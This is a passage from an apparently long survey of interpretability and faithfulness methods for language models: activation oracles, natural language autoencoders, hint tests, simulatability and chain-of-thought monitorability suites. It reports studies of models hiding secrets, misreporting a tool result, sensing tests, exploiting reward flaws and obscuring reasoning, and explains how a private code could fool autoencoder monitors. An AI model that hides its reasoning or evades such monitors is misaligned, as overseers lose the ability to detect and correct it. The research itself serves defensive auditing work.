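h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h when we treat its list of numbers as an arrow. Because v is rescaled, only its direction matters, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers or the difference between two activations.

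Some of the tests used models trained to keep a secret. In one, a model gave hints about a word but never wrote it. An oracle that had seen only the original model's activations during training named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, a model had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time for open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. These rates are low, but the answers weren't in the prompts, so the oracles can't have found them just by reconstructing the text. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks.

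### Blind spots and false confidence

An oracle is a trained network, so it can learn to miss things. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained an oracle on each model's activations. The oracles became worse at finding their own model's secret, although the researchers had expected that they might specialise in it. In the clearest case, oracles recovered the word hidden by the model they were trained on only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 94 per cent for an oracle trained on the original model.

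A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, and removing the oracle's extra training from some middle layers made the right answer more likely. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in all the training activations but was never the answer to a question. The experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the gap was smaller when the model had learned to refuse questions about its secret. Even so, an auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model should also try one trained on the original model.

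Oracles also answer when they have little evidence, and their wording doesn't show it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a usable measure of confidence, with 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless, because one wrote "100" almost every time and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong.

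Asking an oracle the same question 20 times and counting how often its most common answer came back (the agreement rate) worked much better than relying on the confidence it reported. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", an oracle reported 100 per cent confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. The agreement rate was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

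If the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works better still. This raised one oracle's accuracy from 22 to 59 per cent. Most of its wrong free-text answers had been generic words such as "secret" or "password", which it can't choose if they aren't on the list. The hospital robot's engineers could use this method to choose between "the crowd" and "the time of day". The method can't identify a goal that nobody has thought of, because the auditor wouldn't know to list it.

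### Natural language autoencoders

Training on known answers also restricts what a reader can learn, because researchers know the answers for only a narrow range of activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for known answers by training one network to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow channel and then reconstructs it, and here the channel is a text of fewer than 500 tokens.

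Both networks start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged:

- The **verbaliser** receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token. It writes four or five short passages.
- The **reconstructor** receives only that text. It has the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final learned step that converts its last activation into a reconstruction.

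The training loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction,

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. To report how good the result is, they use the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the variance, which is the error from guessing the average every time. If the variance is 0.50 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70, so the text has allowed the reconstructor to remove 70 per cent of that error. A score of 0 means the text was no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

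Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because the verbaliser has never been given an activation from a middle layer in place of a word, and at first it writes nonsense. The researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, snippets of text and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

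The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, each step works like this:

1. Take a batch of activations, with chats and ordinary text given equal weight.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description. The smaller the error, the higher the description's reward.
4. Adjust the verbaliser so that it becomes more likely to write the descriptions that earned the most.
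5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

Suppose a language model is planning the hospital robot's round and is about to put Ward 4 first because of its insulin deadline. The description "text about hospital logistics" might give an error of 0.35, and "hospital schedule in which an insulin deadline decides the order" an error of 0.15, so the verbaliser would learn to produce the second.

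By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The warm start and a penalty that limits how far the verbaliser's output can drift kept the text in English. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

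For the warm start, Opus 4.5 guessed at what a model might be processing, and its guesses may still influence what the verbaliser writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they did not study carefully.

### Editing the text to change the output

Like a probe, a description can match an activation and still name something the model doesn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by editing descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model would normally end the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

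The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's own activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

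The success rate is high enough to show that the description was connected to the output, but adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model reads a note offering a reward for even numbers, and then a user asks for a random odd number. The model almost always replies with an even one and doesn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name a number, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

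Like the swaps that test causal abstractions, these edits show that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

Descriptions can also help explain an answer when the transcript leaves the reason for it unclear. In a test before the release of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model overlooked the tool's result, distrusted it or meant to conceal it.

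The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then reused that answer. References to deception and error appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. To check whether the model had reused a stored answer, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem and later outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. This supports the stored-answer explanation but doesn't establish what the references to deception meant.

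### Invented details

That question is hard to settle because the descriptions regularly include false claims. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call this confabulation or hallucination. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

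Across many texts, the descriptions' claims about themes were true more often than the names and quotations they gave, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. For example, when the model was reading about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description got the general subject right but wrongly claimed that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims were more likely to be true when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

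The reconstructor can help a little with detecting false claims. On average, the reconstruction worsened more when the researchers deleted a true claim from a description than when they deleted a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

All these comparisons concern the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. An auditor is more interested in claims about the model's own processing, such as that it is trying to mislead a grader, and has no transcript to check those against. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer such a claim from the situation instead of finding it in the activation. Given an activation from the clock robot's writer network, it could recognise a hospital in the afternoon and add that the robot was avoiding a crowd, repeating the false reason it was supposed to expose.

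### What a reconstruction score leaves out

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will be able to tell true accounts from false ones. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any rule that exchanges texts one for one. Suppose the verbaliser applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses σ before reading. Then

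R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

so every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is the score. Now let σ swap "the corridor is crowded" with "it is three o'clock". The clock robot's activation would produce a sentence about the crowd, the reconstructor would rebuild the activation as well as ever, and the engineers would mistake it for the camera robot.

*Translating Neuralese* took its phrases from records of how people used them, so the words kept their usual meanings. A reconstructor, however, learns to interpret the words while training with the verbaliser, and the reward doesn't favour an interpretation that people share.

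The proof shows that a misleading pair is possible, not that training produces one. The French translations are evidence against a thorough private code in Anthropic's autoencoders. But in practice, a high score does not guarantee true descriptions. Denamganaï reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard version. A language model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard version, whose share had fallen from 21 per cent during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a more favourable result, a flat rate of false claims, although the two studies used different models and measures.

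Denamganaï tested what a reader can recover, using publicly released autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, along with up to eight alternatives to each account with one or two claims changed. Another language model, the judge, read the autoencoder's description of one activation and tried to pick out the true account.

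A true account can stand out by its wording alone, so the judge also tried with descriptions of the wrong conversations. This gives a baseline for calculating the benefit of the right description:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The score is the average share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the baseline was 0.563, so the gain was 12 per cent of the possible improvement (0.052/0.437). For Gemma, the gain was about 25 per cent. When the judge read the transcript instead, the gain was 92 to 100 per cent.

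The judge could usually tell from the descriptions what a conversation was about, but could rarely tell which details were true. When the wrong accounts came from other conversations, most of the automated readers working from Qwen's descriptions or activations gained between 58 and 74 per cent. An activation oracle did no better on Gemma. The judge gained 19 per cent when it was given the oracle's answer to one generic request instead of the description.

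This test is easier than the tool's intended job, because finding out what is in a transcript doesn't require an autoencoder. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether the tool could show what caused a model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. The models took multiple-choice tests with hints such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)." Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes the model would have chosen that answer anyway. The transcript shows a hint and a matching answer in both cases, but running the question without the hint reveals which case it was. The hospital robot's engineers have the same kind of question when they ask whether the crowd caused the detour.

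The activations contained the information, since a simple probe could separate the two cases with scores between 0.72 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint, and no automated reader that used the descriptions gained more than 8 per cent.

These results come from two fairly small models with one autoencoder each, and the judge saw a description of only one activation at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes across many tokens, which Denamganaï did not test. But the hint test's discouraging results are the most direct evidence available for judging a single claim about a single moment.

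### Rewarding text that answers questions correctly

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attempt to reduce invented content by changing the reward. The method, AVPO, first trains a model to reconstruct the original text from one activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text. During training, a reconstruction receives a higher reward if the answers are correct and if it contains the right names and numbers.

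In a test on 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, each with a patient's name, AVPO invented a name in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 per cent for three readers trained to answer questions directly, including an activation oracle. But AVPO gave the correct name in only 3 per cent of cases, so it improved on the other readers almost entirely by leaving names out. This is still useful to an auditor, because a missing name does less harm than a false one.

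The new reward may not explain most of the improvement. AVPO invented names in only 6 per cent of cases before it was trained with that reward, which suggests that the main benefit came from separating the reconstruction from the answer. The later training helped it recover the general meaning of texts, but also made the output more repetitive and lowered its accuracy on patients' sex from 96 to 70 per cent. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare AVPO with a natural language autoencoder. Their method also aims to recover the text a model read, so it doesn't address false claims about the model's processing.

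### Use in audits and monitors

Auditors have nevertheless found natural language autoencoders useful, mainly as a source of leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one such case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. A few invented details in the descriptions would have made no difference, because the auditors followed a theme that recurred throughout the transcript and then confirmed it in the data.

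A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model showed dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had an autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

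The result also depended on which layer the auditor examined. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the motive. The successful autoencoder revealed the motive even though it had started as a copy of the misaligned model. A reader that shares a suspect model's training therefore does not always have the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found in oracles.

Autoencoders can also detect signs that a model recognises it is being tested, which matters because the model may then behave better. Anthropic found such signs in 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and in 16 per cent of trials in a test of destructive coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website, the figure was below 1 per cent.

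Researchers can't observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the percentage of transcripts with signs of suspicion changed as expected. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic lowered the percentages or left them unchanged. Pushing the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised them, and pushing away from it lowered them. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because a transcript counted if any one of 50 sampled tokens produced a description that mentioned a test. In a blackmail test, the method found fewer cases than reading the model's own written reasoning did.

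The computation required limits wider use of the verbaliser, which writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about 5 million tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

Jack Lindsey reported in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that by December the company was using tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitors on its deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The update also shifted the team's effort from complete explanations of neural networks towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

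Some invented details are acceptable if a monitor is only used to select cases for people to investigate. If the hospital robot's descriptions kept mentioning the afternoon, the engineers would have a reason to test the robot on a public holiday, whether or not they believed the descriptions.

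## Testing whether an explanation is true to the agent

A trip on a quiet public holiday would show that the clock robot's sentence about the crowd is false. Most tests of faithfulness work in the same way. An evaluator changes something, observes what the agent does and compares the result with the explanation. Researchers have developed the tests below mainly for language models, whose explanations are easy to produce in large numbers.

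It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. A hint test needs only a second run of the same question. A prediction test needs many related cases. An attribution test can need hundreds of reruns for a single answer, and a monitor test needs a set of tasks and a second model to do the monitoring.

### Planting a hint

A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions something the evaluator knows affected the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts with a built-in bias, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in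 39 per cent.

Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download):

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence attributing that option to a Stanford professor.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

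The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Suppose a language model plans the hospital robot's rounds, and an evaluator adds a note to 200 requests, saying that the ward manager would visit Ward 4 first. If the note moves Ward 4 to the front in 60 plans and the reasoning acknowledges the note in 45 of those, the score is 75 per cent. The other 140 plans don't count, because there is no evidence that the note affected them.

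The models Young tested switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of hints that claimed the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Because acknowledgement varies so much with the kind of hint, a hospital should test its planner with the kinds of influence it will be exposed to in practice, such as notes from staff.

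The score also depends on how the reasoning is judged. When Young used a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent, probably because reasoning can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. This is one reason not to compare scores across studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

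An evaluator also has to decide which text counts as the explanation. Young's keyword search found signs of the hint in the models' reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so someone who read only its answers would not learn about the hints.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and it asks open-ended questions, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted wrong answer by guessing.

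A pass shows only that the explanation included an influence the evaluator had planted, and the explanation may still omit influences nobody planted. For example, a planner could acknowledge every note about Ward 4 and never mention that it treats afternoons differently.

### When the reasoning leaves out the hint

A failed hint test is harder to interpret, because an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning has to omit things because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a sequence of sentences. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the relevant explanations as unfaithful, so they examined those more closely.

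The first test replaced all the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the text. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the explanations that had failed the hint test, and for one combination of model and hint it changed for 60 per cent.

They also asked the same question many times. If the hint changed the answer in n samples and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it is

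1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 mentions in 20 samples, a single explanation has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, and a set of five has a 45 per cent chance. For one model given the professor hint, the chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 explanations. When the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting, extra samples made little difference on these small models. The rise is partly arithmetic, since any hint that a model mentions occasionally will turn up eventually. An auditor can ask 16 times, but a nurse will read one explanation.

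The most informative check separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. The model can use the hint directly, or the hint can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the second route, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning written with the hint and attached it to the question without the hint:

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning the model wrote for x, and c_h is the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for every model and dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

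So the reasoning affected the answer and wasn't just added afterwards. But it can still leave out what prompted it. Suppose the ward manager's note leads the planner to write a medical argument for visiting Ward 4 first. The argument shapes the plan, but a nurse can't tell from it that the planner would have argued for another ward without the note. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness. Their judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Their conclusions still held when they repeated the first check, and a related one, on explanations that contained no hint-related words.

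### Predicting the agent's next answer

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because better models are less easily swayed by planted hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. Their test doesn't need the model to make a mistake. It measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases:

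1. Give the model a case, such as a description of a patient, and ask it for a decision and an explanation. The decision might be whether the patient has heart disease.
2. Pick another real case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Show a second language model, the predictor, the original case and decision. Have it predict the decision on the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
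4. Give the new case to the original model and score both predictions.

The result is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means they removed 30 per cent of its errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same score, 0.03/0.10 = 0.30, because there was less room to improve. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 that they didn't help, and a negative score that they misled the predictor.

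Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. They averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain across models was 43 per cent for diabetes diagnoses but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

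Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model's reasons. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer, so it can't come entirely from access to earlier written reasoning. This is good evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasons. However, the other models' explanations produced about 90 per cent as much gain, so another capable model, given only the case and the decision, could have supplied most of what the predictor learned.

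Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, but the stated principle could explain only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

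A low gain can result from the model's inconsistency rather than a poor explanation. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason in fewer words and found that NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, one model based its diabetes diagnoses almost entirely on glucose levels. Afterwards it still cited glucose, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and its gain on that dataset fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. An evaluator should therefore ask each question several times and report the measured gain alongside the highest gain that the model's consistency allows. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues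 measured a gain of 35.6 per cent, when the highest possible was 77.8 per cent.

The choice of cases matters even more. Invented cases are less realistic, but real ones preserve the coincidences in the data. As with policy graphs, the clock robot's false sentence about the crowd could score well on ordinary trips, and only cases that vary the crowd and the hour separately would expose it.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the test has other limits. It covers only choices between two options, and extending it to free text is an open problem. The gain is also an average, so a high gain doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is safe to rely on.

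### Comparing what mattered to the decision and the explanation

An attribution test compares the input words that affected the decision with those that affected the explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, applied it to about 85,000 decisions by two small Llama models, with five explanations per decision. In one version of the test, they blanked out different words in 500 copies of the prompt and measured how the probability of the output changed. This gave each word one importance score for the decision and another for the explanation.

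They then ranked the words by each score and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and opposite ones give −1.

Suppose the planner's prompt has four important terms, and their ranks are:

| Term | Rank for the decision | Rank for the explanation | d² |
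|---|---|---|---|
| three o'clock | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| crowded | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| insulin | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| battery | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. An engineer would want to know that the time of day mattered most to the clock robot's decision and least to the explanation.

The correlations in the study were low. On one set of common-sense questions, the larger model averaged 0.18, with its worst explanations averaging 0.05 and its best 0.32. In one example, the smaller model answered a question about sails with "windy". Its best explanation was that wind fills sails, while its worst drew more on the words "calm seas". The scores were almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

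Admoni and colleagues used these scores to train the models to give better-aligned explanations. The improvement carried over to new subjects, but not to a different method of calculating importance, based on the network's gradients (how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input). Before training, the larger model averaged 0.42 on the same questions with the gradient method, more than twice its average with the method that blanks out words. An attribution score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports the method used to calculate it.

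Even a perfect score would show only that the decision and the explanation depended on the same words. "The robot avoids the main corridor because it is crowded" and "the robot doesn't mind that the main corridor is crowded" could both depend heavily on the word "crowded". Admoni and colleagues therefore call the property they measure self-consistency.

### Testing whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour

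A safety officer may not need a full account of how the agent reached a decision. It may be enough to know whether someone reading its output could tell that it was cheating or following an improper influence. OpenAI's researchers measure this directly. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give a second model, the monitor, some of an agent's output and ask it whether the agent did a particular thing. They score the monitor with

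g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The monitor's score is its true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags runs that show the behaviour, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag runs that lack it. Rates of 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 0.72. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores zero.

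Accuracy would be misleading. If an agent cheats in 1 run out of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate, but its g-mean² is zero. Accuracy would also change with how often the agent cheated, even if the monitor was just as good at catching it, so we couldn't use it to compare agents.

OpenAI describes a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They are of three kinds, which differ in how the evaluator knows the right answer:

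| Kind | How the evaluator knows what happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Adding something to the input changes the agent's behaviour | A patient's own diagnosis added to a medical case |
| Process | Every known correct solution uses one of a few methods | A physics problem about a muon that can be solved with time dilation or a few other routes |
| Outcome-property | The result itself reveals the behaviour | An impossible programming task whose tests nevertheless pass, so the agent must have tampered with them |

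Intervention evaluations extend the hint test to agents that don't always give the same answer. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25 per cent of the time without a hint and 85 per cent with one. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71 per cent, though the evaluator can't tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor a true positive rate of 1 if it flags at least 71 per cent of the hinted answers. If it flags 60 per cent, its true positive rate is 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85.

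In this calculation, noise can look like an effect. With limited samples, a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect about half the time, and the monitor is then penalised for missing an influence that never existed. In one evaluation, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run for this reason. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that uses 60 per cent of the samples to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. After the correction, too few cases from late in training qualified for the researchers to report a score.

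The main finding was that most of the reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, though less when the monitor saw only the agent's reply and not its new reasoning. The clearest weakness was very low monitorability on Scruples, a set of real-life disputes used to test whether a model sides with its user.

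Guan and colleagues also checked that the suite could detect hidden reasoning. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its score dropped sharply. They penalised another for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking, and its score fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer with a smaller suite could easily have missed the drop.

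These results are for models available in 2025. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, in line with the wider decline in readable reasoning. They propose five indicators for developers to publish, including faithfulness scores and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had together reported all five, but no single company had. Because developers mostly use private evaluations, outsiders can't readily compare their figures.

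### Testing the tests

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so one way to check these tests is to create models whose reasons differ in a known way. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made one version of a model treat it as fact that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another version that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

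A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. If Z is the set of explanation pairs, u is the faithful one in each pair and v the unfaithful one, a test F has the diagnosticity

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[F(u) > F(v)],

which is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Guessing would give 0.5.

The study covered seven tests, four tasks and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. No test beat chance on every task with both models. The most reliable test rephrases the early part of the written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. On an analogy task, an attribution test similar to Admoni and colleagues' ranked 94 per cent of pairs correctly for one model but only 32 per cent for the other. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than chance.

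Tests that gave only a pass or a fail did worst, with scores near zero, partly because the formula counts a test as wrong when it gives both explanations the same mark. When the researchers changed several of the tests to give graded scores, the results improved greatly. One test's score rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on simple facts.

The edits may not always have worked. On the analogy task, the models often gave the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one, which suggests that they hadn't absorbed the new facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) have also built a framework with known answers, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that such answers hold only for the tasks and interventions that produced them. These results are therefore a reason to distrust any single score, but they don't show that all the tests are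 worthless, and they don't cover newer forms of the tests, such as NSG with real cases or OpenAI's suite.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do well on one test and then checked whether their scores on the others rose too, as they should if all the tests measure the same thing. Among tests that alter the written reasoning, scores rose in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. Training on a test that removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights raised scores on tests of the reasoning text more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. A developer who reports an improvement on one test may therefore have improved something that the others don't measure.

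### Faithfulness and monitorability

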